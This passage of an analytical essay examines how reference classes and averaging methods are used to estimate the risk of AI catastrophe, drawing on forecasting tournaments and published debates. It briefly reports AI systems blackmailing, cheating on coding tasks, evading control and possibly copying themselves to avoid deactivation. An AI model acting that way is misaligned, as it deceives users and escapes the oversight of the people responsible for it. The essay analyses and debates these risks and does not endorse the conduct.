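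*Contrarianism and reference class forecasting* (2009) offers a reply to these arguments. In it, taw estimated that even a fairly bad reference class is far more reliable than the best detailed reasoning we can realistically expect, because people are spectacularly bad at such reasoning, while a class sets hard limits within which the truth almost always lies.

Yudkowsky himself had stated the stronger half of this argument in *The Outside View's Domain*, a 2008 dialogue between Plato and a critic. Plato says that a poor estimate can still be the best available. Someone who has only observed sleeping humans, and has to guess how long a cat sleeps, should start from eight hours. Cats sleep much longer, but the guess is better than none. The critic answers that one sign of an unreliable estimate is that there are many competing reference classes. For example, the real Plato argued that life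 must follow death because waking follows sleep, but one could equally compare a life to a candle, which does not relight itself after burning out.

Taw's claim about hard limits fails when the classes disagree. Taw's own class puts the chance of a new world close to zero. Hanson, also taking an outside view of how history changes, told Yudkowsky he gave a chance of one-quarter to one-half that the series of growth modes would *not* continue roughly as before, and so at least an even chance that it would. Both sets of limits can't be right, so using a reference class doesn't by itself protect a forecaster who picks a poor one.

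But one commenter on Kokotajlo's post noted that people in forecasting tournaments also have many classes to choose from for any political event, choose partly by intuition, and still do well. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor quote the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock on whether Greece would leave the euro, which a forecaster could have compared to failed negotiations, countries withdrawing from international agreements, or forced changes of currency. The commenter allowed that the problem might be much larger outside such tournaments. It very probably is for AI catastrophe, because most tournament questions resolve soon enough for forecasters to learn which comparisons work.

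Taw also asked whether any evidence showed that Yudkowsky's weak predictions from causes do better than chance. Hanson doubted it, but said he would defer to systematic data. His proposed list of past disputes could provide such data if it also recorded which view each style of analysis had favoured at the time.

It would be hard to compile a fair list of past cases to test how well reasoning from causes predicts catastrophe. Molina and Rowland's warning about the ozone layer would count in favour of such reasoning. Teller's fear that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere would count against it, though his colleagues also reasoned from causes to show that he was wrong. The people coding the cases would need to record the arguments without knowing the outcomes, and to include disputes that are now largely forgotten.

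Without that list, people argue about individuals' records. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* aims to publicise the negative side of Yudkowsky's record for newcomers who know only his successes. Yudkowsky thinks he came out of his debate with Hanson better than Hanson did. Each side has to decide which of his many statements count as predictions, so the dispute over which cases to count recurs within one person's record.

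### Whether a causal story can fail a test

In 2008 Yudkowsky said that arguing about causes has one clear advantage over arguing by analogy. Two people who disagree about how something works inside will eventually find out who was right, but no experiment can show whether life is more like sleep or more like a candle. His critics now say that his case against AI has lost this advantage.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) examine Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which argues that training gives AI systems strange preferences that will lead them to kill everyone once they are powerful enough. The three founded the AI company Mechanize and have a stake in the answer, since critics tell them their work will destroy the world. They call the book's method closer to theology than to science, and object that its theory makes predictions about future superintelligent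 systems but no testable ones about the systems that come before. When today's AI behaves well, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that developers trained it to seem friendly, so its friendliness is little evidence of its motives. Barnett and colleagues respond that, by this reasoning, a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone.

They have found a real inconsistency. Yudkowsky and Soares also list bad behaviour by AI systems, including blackmail and cheating on coding tasks, and say that it looks just like what their theory predicts. If bad behaviour is evidence for a theory, its absence is evidence against it. Suppose that testers would find such behaviour 90% of the time if the theory is right and 60% of the time if it is wrong. Finding it would then favour the theory by a Bayes factor of 1.5 (90/60), and not finding it would count against the theory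 by a factor of 4 (40/10).

Barnett and colleagues read the list differently. Because blackmail and antisemitism are human failings, they think these cases are better evidence that AI picks up human drives than that its drives are alien. One reader replied that this hardly matters, because a superintelligence with ordinary selfish human motives would be dangerous too. Another argued that we should not expect some of the feared behaviour until systems are very capable, and that a logical argument still counts when there is nothing yet to measure.

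Yudkowsky had answered the general charge the year before. In *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology* he imagines a salesman for a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays early investors with later investors' money. The salesman points out that everyone who withdrew their money after two years received 144% of it. He dismisses his critic's theory as unfalsifiable because the critic can't say when the scheme will collapse. But the salesman also relies on a theory, that whatever produced the past payments will keep producing them. And a claim isn't more likely to be true because it is easy to refute. A single toss can refute the claim that a coin always lands heads but not the claim that it is fair, and this is no reason to believe the first claim.

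This refutes the idea that an untestable forecast must be false, but it does much less to show that Yudkowsky's forecast is true. We readily distrust the salesman because many schemes like his have collapsed, which gives us an excellent reference class. Someone who had never heard of financial fraud would find the critic's story clever but unproven, which is roughly how many people see the case for AI catastrophe.

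Barnett and colleagues also extrapolate. They point out that developers made cars and planes safer by fixing each fault as it appeared, and that AI systems became much more controllable in the same way between GPT-1 and GPT-5. They expect this to continue because they think AI will pass through a long period in which it can resist control in some circumstances but could not defeat everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares think that what people learn in that period may fail on the first system that could defeat everyone. The two sides disagree about causes, and part of their disagreement is testable. Yudkowsky and Soares should become less confident if fixes for weaker systems keep working on much stronger ones, and Barnett and colleagues should become less confident if the fixes keep failing.

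### Deciding without a number

A government that refuses to estimate the risk still has to permit things or forbid them. Suppose a measure costs C and would remove a fraction r of the risk of a catastrophe whose harm is H. It is worth its cost if the probability of the catastrophe is higher than

C / (r × H)

If each life is valued at $1 million, losing all eight billion people would be a harm of $8,000 trillion. A measure that costs $1 trillion and would halve the chance of that loss is worth its cost if the chance is above 1 in 4,000, or 0.025%. A government that accepts those figures but rejects the measure because nobody can know the probability is acting as if the probability were below 0.025%.

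However, we can infer the government's belief about the risk from its decision only if we know what it thinks of the measure. If it expects the measure to remove 1% of the risk instead of half, the threshold rises to 1.25%. If it expects the measure to backfire, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect of restrictions on AI, it can refuse however high it thinks the risk is. It might also refuse on principle, as courts exclude some evidence regardless of what it would prove.

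Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. A measure with significant downsides whose only benefit is a lower risk of extinction can never meet the second condition, so applying the rule to such measures gives the same result as assuming the probability is zero. The reader who said that uncertainty cuts both ways also asked whether policies should have to help if the risk is high. Requiring developers to report serious incidents might pass both tests, but a long pause in development would not.

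Narayanan and Kapoor don't entirely avoid numbers either. When Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%, they said this was about a thousand times higher than they would call optimistic. By that standard, an optimist would put the chance at no more than about 0.015%. This is not their estimate of the risk, but a government that adopted it would reject the trillion-dollar measure, which it would accept if it believed the chance was 0.1%.

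Another reader of their essay raised what may be the best objection to using a single figure. For an asteroid, the relevant probability is the chance of an impact if nobody intervenes. AI has no such baseline, because it wouldn't exist without human activity, and the companies that build it also try to make it do what they want. Someone who puts the risk at 10% therefore hasn't specified what safety work they assume or how much a particular law would reduce the risk. A government needs to know that reduction, which is the probability multiplied by r, the fraction of the risk the law would remove.

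The government could use a range of probabilities instead of a single estimate. Many decisions would be the same at any probability between 0.01% and 10%, so the dispute over reference classes doesn't matter for them. But the threshold for the trillion-dollar measure lies inside that range, so the government would have to decide which part of the range to take more seriously.

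## Ways of combining several classes

If every reference class is a poor match for AI, a forecaster can use several rather than defend one as the best. The forecaster still has to choose which classes to include, how much weight to give each, and how to combine the estimates. Any of these choices can change the answer as much as the choice of a single class would.

### Two ways to average

Suppose four classes give estimates of 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 20% for the chance of catastrophe, and a forecaster trusts them equally. The arithmetic mean of these estimates is 6.5%. The main alternative is to take the geometric mean of the odds.

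1. Turn each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p). The four become 0.0010, 0.0101, 0.0526 and 0.25.
2. Multiply the four together and take the fourth root, which gives 0.0191.
3. Turn this back into a probability: 0.0191 / 1.0191, or 1.9%.

If someone then proposes a fifth class with an estimate of one in a million, the arithmetic mean falls to 5.2% and the geometric mean to about 0.3%, a seventh of what it was.

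The arithmetic mean is the right rule if one of the classes is the correct comparison and the forecaster doesn't know which. A one-in-four chance that the 20% class is correct adds five percentage points to the combined estimate, however low the other estimates are. The geometric mean suits cases where every class is an imperfect measurement of the same odds, as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. In that case, an estimate of one in a million is a good reason to think the other four are too high.

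The classes proposed for AI look more like competing alternatives than repeated measurements, which favours the arithmetic mean. But probably none of them is exactly right, in which case neither rule has a firm justification.

Both rules are also easy to exploit. Under the arithmetic mean, someone can raise a low average by nearly five percentage points by getting a class with a 50% estimate accepted at a tenth of the weight. Under the geometric mean, one extremely low estimate can outweigh all the others, and an estimate of exactly zero makes the result zero. Toby Ord's point about uncertainty between his prior and MacAskill's depended on using the arithmetic mean. With nine-tenths of the weight on MacAskill's prior, the arithmetic mean was still about 0.5%, but the geometric mean would be about 1 in 20 quadrillion.

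### Freitas-Groff's six classes

Tom Davidson averaged over several classes to estimate when AGI might arrive. The fullest attempt to do this for catastrophe is *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), in which the economist Freitas-Groff collected dozens of estimates and sorted them into six classes. The study won a second prize of $37,500 in Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest. Freitas-Groff calls the work rough and wants people to adjust the results in light of specific arguments. He considers reference class tennis a real problem but not a fatal one, because some classes are more plausible than others, and because listing them at least shows which ones a person must rely on to reach a very high or very low figure.

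For the fifty years after someone builds superhuman AI, he estimates the chance that it causes human extinction and the share of the resources now available to people that it will control.

The species class comes from the common argument that such an AI would be to people what people are to gorillas. The class of known threats includes asteroids, exploding stars, biological weapons and nuclear war. For current AI systems, he extrapolates from recorded accidents to one that kills eight billion people, and from the tasks that machines already do to their future share of the economy. Product defects include recalls of cars, drugs and meat. He uses governments and companies only to estimate control, on the theory that an organisation is more intelligent than any of its members.

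| Class | Extinction, arithmetic mean | Extinction, geometric mean | Control, arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly dominant species | 6.7% | 0.52% | 6.0% |
| Known extinction threats | 0.005% | 0.0004% | – |
| Earlier inventions | 3.9% | 2.8% | 13.7% |
| Current AI systems | 0.07% | 0.14% | 30.5% |
| Product defects | 2.3% | 0.06% | – |
| Governments and companies | – | – | 20.0% |
| All classes, weighted | 3.75% | 0.03% | 15.7% |

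Freitas-Groff concludes that worrying about AI is not a case of Pascal's mugging, an argument that relies on a tiny chance of an enormous loss. He also finds that most classes don't support a chance of doom above 50%.

The arithmetic mean for extinction, 3.75%, is more than a hundred times the geometric mean because of how he weights the classes. He says he trusts the species class most and known threats second. The averages he reports for ten and fifty years imply weights of roughly 53% for species, 40% for known threats and 7% for the other three extinction classes together. The species class therefore supplies about 95% of the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean is so low mainly because of the known threats. Without them it would be about 0.6%, twenty times higher, while the arithmetic mean would rise only to about 6%.

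Very small numbers need special treatment under the geometric mean. Freitas-Groff's list of known threats includes an upper bound of 1 in 10^660 a year on the chance that the vacuum of space collapses. If that figure were taken at face value and weighted equally with the other 15 yearly figures, it would lower their geometric mean by about 40 orders of magnitude. His published average is far too high to have included it that way. When an estimate is exactly zero, he replaces it with the next lowest in the group. This is reasonable, but it has an odd effect in the row for current AI systems, where the geometric mean is higher than the arithmetic one because he replaced the zeros only for the geometric mean. He also warns that no statistical distribution he tried fitted the accident data.

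The figures for control need more caution. The species estimates are shares, such as the half of the world's habitable land that people use, while the estimate from inventions is the probability that a major invention transforms society, so an average of them is neither a share nor a probability. Control also isn't necessarily a catastrophe, since Freitas-Groff allows that an AI in charge of many resources might increase what humanity can achieve. The 15.7% is therefore closer to an estimate of transformation.

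He also reports a geometric mean of 25.8% for control within fifty years, but this is probably an error. The same method gives only 3.3% for the share that AI eventually controls, although the eventual figure is at least as high as the fifty-year one in every class. If the four classes have equal weight, the fifty-year figure is about 5%. That is roughly 150 times the geometric mean for extinction, so his main finding, that control is much more likely than extinction, still holds.

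Freitas-Groff leaves out failed prophecies, which sceptics cite more than any other class. He includes only known threats with estimates based on data, and explicitly excludes supernatural ones. Their absence matters less than one might expect. Under the Jeffreys formula, two hundred failed dates for the end of the world give an estimate of 0.25%. Giving that estimate a tenth of the total weight would lower the arithmetic mean from 3.75% to 3.4%, but raise the geometric mean from 0.03% to 0.04%. The record of prophecy seems to count heavily against an estimate of 10%, but 0.25% is still much higher than the risk from asteroids.

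### What counts as one case

Freitas-Groff's result depends mostly on which animals count as newly dominant. About half of all species of large animals died out between roughly 40,000 and 4,000 years ago, shortly after people arrived. If only humans count, the base rate is 50%. But other apes are intelligent too, and as far as he knows none has driven another species to extinction. So he also divides the 50% by the eight species of great ape and, in a separate estimate, by the roughly 450 species of primate. He does the same with the share of today's mammal species that may be extinct within a century.

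| Newcomers counted | Large animal species lost, per newcomer | Mammal species projected to be lost, per newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Humans only | 50% | 15.9% |
| Great apes | 6.25% | 2.0% |
| All primates | 0.11% | 0.04% |

Because the species class carries just over half the weight, this choice nearly determines the total. Freitas-Groff's overall arithmetic mean would have been about 27% if he had used only the 50% figure for that class, and about 0.2% if he had used only the 0.11% figure. He includes all these versions in the average instead of choosing one. He also includes figures for mammals that people introduced to islands, where each new predator raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points.

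Which version is best depends on what one expects of the AI, so defining the class still involves the inside view. Freitas-Groff quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. A moderate advantage in intelligence evidently isn't enough for that kind of control, which supports counting the other primates. But the study is about AI that exceeds human abilities in every area. Someone who thinks such AI would put people in the position of the mammoths rather than the mice has a good reason to count only humans.

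The 50% figure also has less support than it seems to. Many species died out, but the same newcomer, humans, was involved each time, so these extinctions are closer to one observation than to dozens. AI also differs from these cases because people choose how to build and train it, whereas mammoths had no control over what the humans who hunted them were like.

Inventions raise a similar problem. Freitas-Groff went through a timeline of historic inventions and picked out those for which he could imagine a story ending in something like human extinction. None did, so he uses the Jeffreys formula to estimate the probability. If he groups the inventions into categories, so that a later weapon which replaces an earlier one isn't counted again, the estimate is 5%, which corresponds to nine cases. If he counts every invention, it is 0.6%, or 81 cases. Surviving nine categories rules out very little,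 because even a 40% chance of extinction from each would leave a 1% chance of surviving them all. He therefore regards these estimates as upper bounds. The choice hardly affects the overall average, because earlier inventions have at most 7% of the weight. Switching from 5% to 0.6% changes the average by at most about 0.3 percentage points.

### Letting the data choose

Some proposals try to replace this kind of judgment with a rule. The simplest is to look only at cases that belong to all the classes. However, the base rates of two classes put almost no limit on the base rate of their overlap. Suppose 50 of 1,000 warnings about new technologies came true, as did 20 of 100 warnings by specialists. If ten warnings belong to both classes, anywhere from none to all ten may have come true. Someone has to check those ten, and a rate based on so few cases will be imprecise. If none came true, the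 Jeffreys formula gives 4.5%. If the overlap contains no cases, which is roughly the situation with AI, the formula gives 50%, a figure that comes entirely from the prior.

Reichenbach's rule is to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics, which stops the narrowing before the cases run out. It works well in medicine. Höltgen gives the example of the actress Angelina Jolie, whose doctors told her she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, presumably based on data from women with the same genetic mutation. The average for all women would have been accurate across the population but useless to her. Höltgen adds that two doctors who choose the same class may still give different numbers, because they may use different statistical tables.

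The rule doesn't specify how much data is enough, which depends on how rare the outcome is. Measuring a rate of about 10% to within three percentage points takes around 100 cases. Measuring a rate of about 0.1% with the same relative precision takes around 11,000. Estimating the rate of a rarer disaster therefore requires a wider class, whose members will resemble the case at hand less.

In 2009 the legal scholar Edward Cheng proposed that courts treat the choice of class as a problem of model selection, for which statisticians already have methods. One is the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a model for fitting the data and penalises it for each number it has to estimate:

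AIC = 2 × (number of rates estimated) − 2 × (log-likelihood)

The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to what actually happened, and the model with the lowest score on the criterion is preferred. Suppose 8 of 40 warnings by specialists came true, and 4 of 80 warnings by other people did. Treating all 120 as one class with a rate of 10% scores 80.0. Splitting them into two classes, with rates of 20% and 5%, scores 75.8, so the split is better. With a quarter of the data, 2 of 10 and 1 of 20, the rates are the same, but the single class scores 21.5 and the split scores 21.9, so by this criterion there is too little data to justify splitting.

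This method is an improvement when outcomes vary, but with human extinction they don't. If no case in any class has ended in extinction, a rate of zero fits all of them perfectly, and splitting the class can't improve the fit. The penalty then always favours the widest class, regardless of its relevance. The method also compares models only on the same set of cases, so it can help decide whether to separate specialists from other people, but not whether the cases should be warnings or species such as mammoths.

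Partial pooling avoids choosing between a narrow class and the wider one that contains it. It pulls the narrow estimate towards the wide one, and pulls harder when the narrow class has few cases. A simple version is

estimate = (successes + k × wide rate) / (cases + k)

where k sets the strength of the pull. With k = 20 and a wide rate of 10%, two successes in ten cases give 13.3%. With forty successes in two hundred, the estimate is 19.1%, close to the narrow class's own 20%. Statisticians can estimate k from the data. If specialists in different fields have had much the same success rate, k should be large, and if their records differ widely it should be small.

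Partial pooling is probably the best of these methods for ordinary forecasting, since it uses all the data and has no sudden cut-off. But the narrow class that matters here, the arrival of machines more capable than people, has no cases, so the formula returns the rate for the wide class unchanged. A forecaster who places AI among inventions gets the rate for inventions, and one who places it among dominant species gets the rate for species. The forecaster has to choose the wide class before using partial pooling, and people disagree about that choice.

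### Updating the weights

Another proposal is to keep the rival classes and adjust their weights as evidence comes in. The forecaster treats each class as a hypothesis about what AI is like, gives it a starting weight, and multiplies that weight by the probability of each new observation under that hypothesis.

Suppose a forecaster gives two classes equal weight. The chance of catastrophe is 1% if AI is compared with inventions and 20% if it is compared with dominant species, so the average is 10.5%. Researchers then test whether stronger AI systems try to evade human control more often than weaker ones, even after developers have tried to prevent it. Before the tests, the forecaster put the probability that they would at 60% if AI is like a new species and 20% if it is like an ordinary invention. If the tests show that they do, the calculation is as follows.

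1. Multiply each weight by the probability of the result: 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 for species and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for inventions.
2. Divide each by their sum, 0.40. The new weights are 75% and 25%.
3. Average the estimates again: 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 1% = 15.25%.

If the tests don't find it, the weights become one-third and two-thirds, and the estimate falls to 7.3%.

This also shows how to apply new evidence to an arithmetic mean. If evidence with a Bayes factor of 20 is applied to the 6.5% average of the four classes, the result is 58%. Applying it to each class and then averaging gives only 38%, because the weights stay the same. Evidence of danger should also raise the weights of the classes that gave danger a higher probability, and with that change the second calculation gives 58% too. The geometric mean of odds gives 28% in either order with the weights unchanged, which makes it convenient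 for combining estimates before assessing the evidence.

The 60% and the 20% are the method's weak point. A record of inventions contains no prediction about how AI systems will behave in tests, so the forecaster has to work one out by thinking about causes. Two people with the same classes and the same starting weights can therefore still update in opposite directions. The method does make them write down what they expect before they see the result, which would improve on most of the present debate. But the weights will change slowly if the classes lead people to expect much the same results until AI is already very powerful.

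### Counting the same evidence twice

In *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting*, SilasBarta suggested putting a disputed claim in every class where it fits and multiplying the prior by a Bayes factor for each. He added that one would then have to discount for the correlation between the classes. This discount can cancel most of the support that a claim seems to gain from belonging to several classes.

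In a hypothetical set of 1,000 past warnings, 100 came true, so the prior is 10%. Specialists gave 60 of the 100 true warnings (60%) and 180 of the 900 false ones (20%), a Bayes factor of 3. Scientific journals carried 50 of the true warnings and 150 of the false ones, which is also a factor of 3. If a new warning comes from a specialist and appears in a journal, multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 9 by both factors gives 9 to 9, or 50%.

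But suppose that only specialists published in journals. Then the warnings with both features are the 200 in journals, of which 50 came true, so the correct estimate is 25% and the second factor should have been 1. Multiplying would have been right only if specialists were no more likely than anyone else to publish in a journal, both among true warnings and among false ones. People who argue for taking AI warnings seriously often list the seniority, prizes and publications of those who give them, and the number of signatures on their open letters. These are largely the same people, so each item adds much less than it would alone.

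Sceptics make the same mistake when they count one forecast of doom three times, as an apocalyptic prophecy, as media hype and as a failed technology prediction.

Averaging is safer because the result can't exceed the highest estimate, but duplicates still distort it. If the 20% class in the first example appears twice under different names, the arithmetic mean rises from 6.5% to 9.2% and the geometric mean from 1.9% to 3.1%. Freitas-Groff gives less weight to estimates that he considers largely redundant. This is necessary because his species class contains several versions of the same prehistoric extinctions. He again uses his own judgment to decide how redundant two estimates are.

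### An experiment with language models

Researchers can test some of these methods on questions that are soon answered, though not on human extinction. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) gave four language models 100 yes-or-no questions on subjects such as elections, conflicts, share prices and the weather. All the questions were about events in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. The models answered each question under 38 prompts. The control prompt asked only for a probability. Another told the model to think of different reference classes, estimate a probability for each, and combine the estimates according to how informative they were about the case.

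The researchers measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

| Prompt | Change in Brier score compared with the control |
|---|---|
| Ask in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur | −0.014 |
| Start from one base rate, then adjust | −0.011 |
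| Combine several reference classes | −0.004 |
| Start from a prior and update it step by step | +0.030 |

Combining several classes made no detectable difference. The two prompts about a single frequency did slightly better, but the improvement was statistically significant only in a simpler analysis that ignored differences between questions and between models. The prompt for explicit Bayesian updating made the forecasts clearly worse. It also moved them further from 50%, to an average distance of 20 points, compared with 13 for the control. Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that the models imitated the form of Bayesian reasoning without doing the reasoning. In a second study, they added two models trained to reason before answering and tried longer prompts that combined several techniques. None of these reliably improved accuracy either.

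The result is a reason not to assume that a more elaborate procedure is more accurate. But it is weak evidence about the procedure itself, because the models date from 2024 and were poor forecasters. Their average scores in the first study were between 0.208 and 0.227, not far below the 0.25 earned by always answering 50%. The models also had no data to count, so they had to invent their own classes and base rates. And many of the questions had an obvious record to consult, such as whether a French weather station would be warmer a week later, so there was little to gain from considering a second class.

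## What forecasting results show about the choice

People have also competed to forecast AI, and enough questions have resolved to compare the competitors' accuracy. The non-profit Forecasting Research Institute ran the largest contest about human extinction, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

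Participants could not be rewarded after the fact for correctly predicting extinction, so on such questions they earned rewards for predicting each other's forecasts. This method has worked where researchers could check it, for instance on the effects of Covid-19 policies. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor object that it assumes people get closer to the truth by trying harder, which is doubtful when there is little evidence to find.

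The table shows the estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100.

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

The experts' median estimate is eight times the superforecasters'. The experts also disagree among themselves, with an upper quartile 48 times the lower.

Base rates explain little of this spread. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the participants' written explanations, which the institute published at length, mostly contain speculation rather than quantitative models. For example, participants suggested that an AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make its computers run faster, or that it might look for resources in space and leave us alone.

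### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

In April and May 2023, the institute ran a smaller study to find the source of the disagreement. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that they recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The other 11 participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who were worried about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended many of this second group.

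For eight weeks the sceptics and the worried participants read, argued online and questioned each other in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant 31. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse that lasts at least a million years, by 2100. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%.

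Each side could summarise the other's best arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to be why they stayed so far apart. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six did so because governments and the public had begun to react to GPT-4, which had just come out. Only one cited a base rate, having learned more about how often other species died out after humans arose.

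Participants mentioned several reference classes, including the Industrial Revolution, the extinctions that followed the arrival of *Homo sapiens*, economic growth after earlier inventions, and past scares such as the Y2K bug. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from what happened to less intelligent species when a more intelligent one arrived, although some of its members thought base rates were of little use here. Each group's classes fit its conclusions, but may not have led to them. People may equally have picked classes that suited what they already believed. We can't tell which from this study, because nobody assigned the classes at random.

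How people set up the problem may matter as much as which past cases they choose. One worried participant observed that sceptics list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, while worried participants list the things that must go right for it to survive. If five steps to disaster each have a 25% chance, the risk is about 0.1%. If three conditions for survival each have a 93% chance, the risk is about 20%. The inputs are invented, but the resulting risks are close to the two groups' medians, and neither calculation uses a reference class.

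The groups also disagreed much less about whether AI would ever do great harm than about when. Both expected AI to outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 (the median probability was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the worried group). Rosenberg and colleagues then asked about a wider set of bad outcomes: extinction, the loss of half the population, or a severe fall in human well-being.

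| When AI first causes one of these outcomes | Sceptics' median | Worried group's median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

The median sceptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, and the median worried participant expected this in 2045. If the sceptics were judging AI by past changes that were slow, that could explain much of the difference. It explains less well why the two groups disagreed about extinction by 2100. The sceptics' medians for the separate ways AI could cause extinction by then were between 0.01% and 0.03%, so they expected nearly all of this century's possible bad outcomes to fall short of extinction.

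### How little the nearer events would settle

Participants proposed about 250 events that might change their minds, and the researchers turned the most promising into questions whose answers would be known by 2030. The best question for bringing the groups together was whether METR, the non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI can complete, or a similar body would conclude that leading AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation "in the wild". The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and the median worried participant 25%.

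Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with a typical pair who start 22.7 percentage points apart, a sceptic at 0.2% and a worried participant at 22.9%.

1. If evaluators find these abilities, the sceptic would go to 0.22% and the other to 30.5%, so the gap would grow to about 30.3 points.
2. If they don't, the estimates would be just under 0.2% and 19.4%, and the gap would shrink to 19.2 points.
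3. Combining the pair's own forecasts puts the chance of a positive finding at about 22%.
4. The expected gap is therefore 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.6 points.

The best question they found would narrow the gap by about one point, or 5%. Most of that change would come from the case in which nothing alarming happens and the worried participant becomes slightly less concerned.

This is partly arithmetic, because a forecaster's present estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later. Someone at 0.1% can therefore give at most a one-in-ten chance that their estimate will ever reach 1%. So the sceptics could say that a finding by METR would raise their median tenfold, to 1%, and still expect their estimates to hardly change.

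But the two groups also relied on different authorities. If three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates by 2030, the median worried participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic's would not change. For the sceptics, the most informative question was whether the median estimate among the tournament's superforecasters would reach 5%. Each side mostly trusted people who reasoned as it did. Changing the reference class would not remove that difference, so the choice of class probably explains only part of the disagreement.

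### Training people to use base rates

The best evidence that thinking about base rates improves forecasts comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. It took part in tournaments on world politics that the American intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2015. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang, Chen, Mellers and Tetlock, 2016) compared forecasters who took a training course with a control group. The course lasted less than an hour, yet in each of four years the people who took it had Brier scores 6% to 11% better than the control group's.

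The course first taught people to look for comparison classes, but it also taught them to search for better information, update as news came in, use statistical models and review their mistakes. Chang and colleagues said that later research should find out which parts of the training worked. So the result supports a set of habits that includes using base rates, but we can't say how much that habit contributed.

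The questions were also short-term. In a later comparison by Good Judgment Inc., which grew out of the project, the average question was open for 214 days. Most evidence on this kind of forecasting covers two years or less. Rosenberg and colleagues cite one study by Tetlock and others that covers 25 years, in which experts beat simple extrapolation from base rates on at least some kinds of question. They were still much less accurate over 25 years than over two.

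A forecaster who learned from the Good Judgment Project to start from a base rate would still have to choose which base rate to use for AI, and practice on questions about world politics offers little help with that choice.

### Scoring the tournament's AI questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities each group had given to what happened in AI.

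| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress than there was, and the superforecasters were further off on every question. Dividing one column by the other gives a Bayes factor of between 2 and 4 in favour of the experts for each outcome. The four outcomes aren't independent, because they all came from the same general improvement in language models, and a person who missed that would miss all four. Multiplying the factors, which gives about 65, therefore overstates the evidence. A fair combined figure is between 3 and 65, nearer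 the lower end.

Over all 38 questions, though, the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, and the experts were further off. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, while the actual cost was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, the experts forecast 60 times the true amount and the superforecasters 32 times. Assuming that the world changes slowly worked well for hydrogen but badly for language models.

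Individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that nothing would change or a rule that the current trend would continue. The median of everybody's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. These results are weaker evidence for extrapolation than they seem. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen, and such questions would make any cautious rule look more accurate than it is.

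### Todd's scoring

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, checked forecasts from the 18 months up to October 2026, including his own. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI researchers had underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. According to Todd, what company heads promised within six months usually took six to eighteen months.

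The errors were largest in mathematics. In August 2025 Todd forecast that by the end of 2026 AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems. His forecast was higher than most, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a survey from December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an unsolved problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar reward each. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formally validating the result could take several years. He had given AI a 7% chance of doing so by December 2027.

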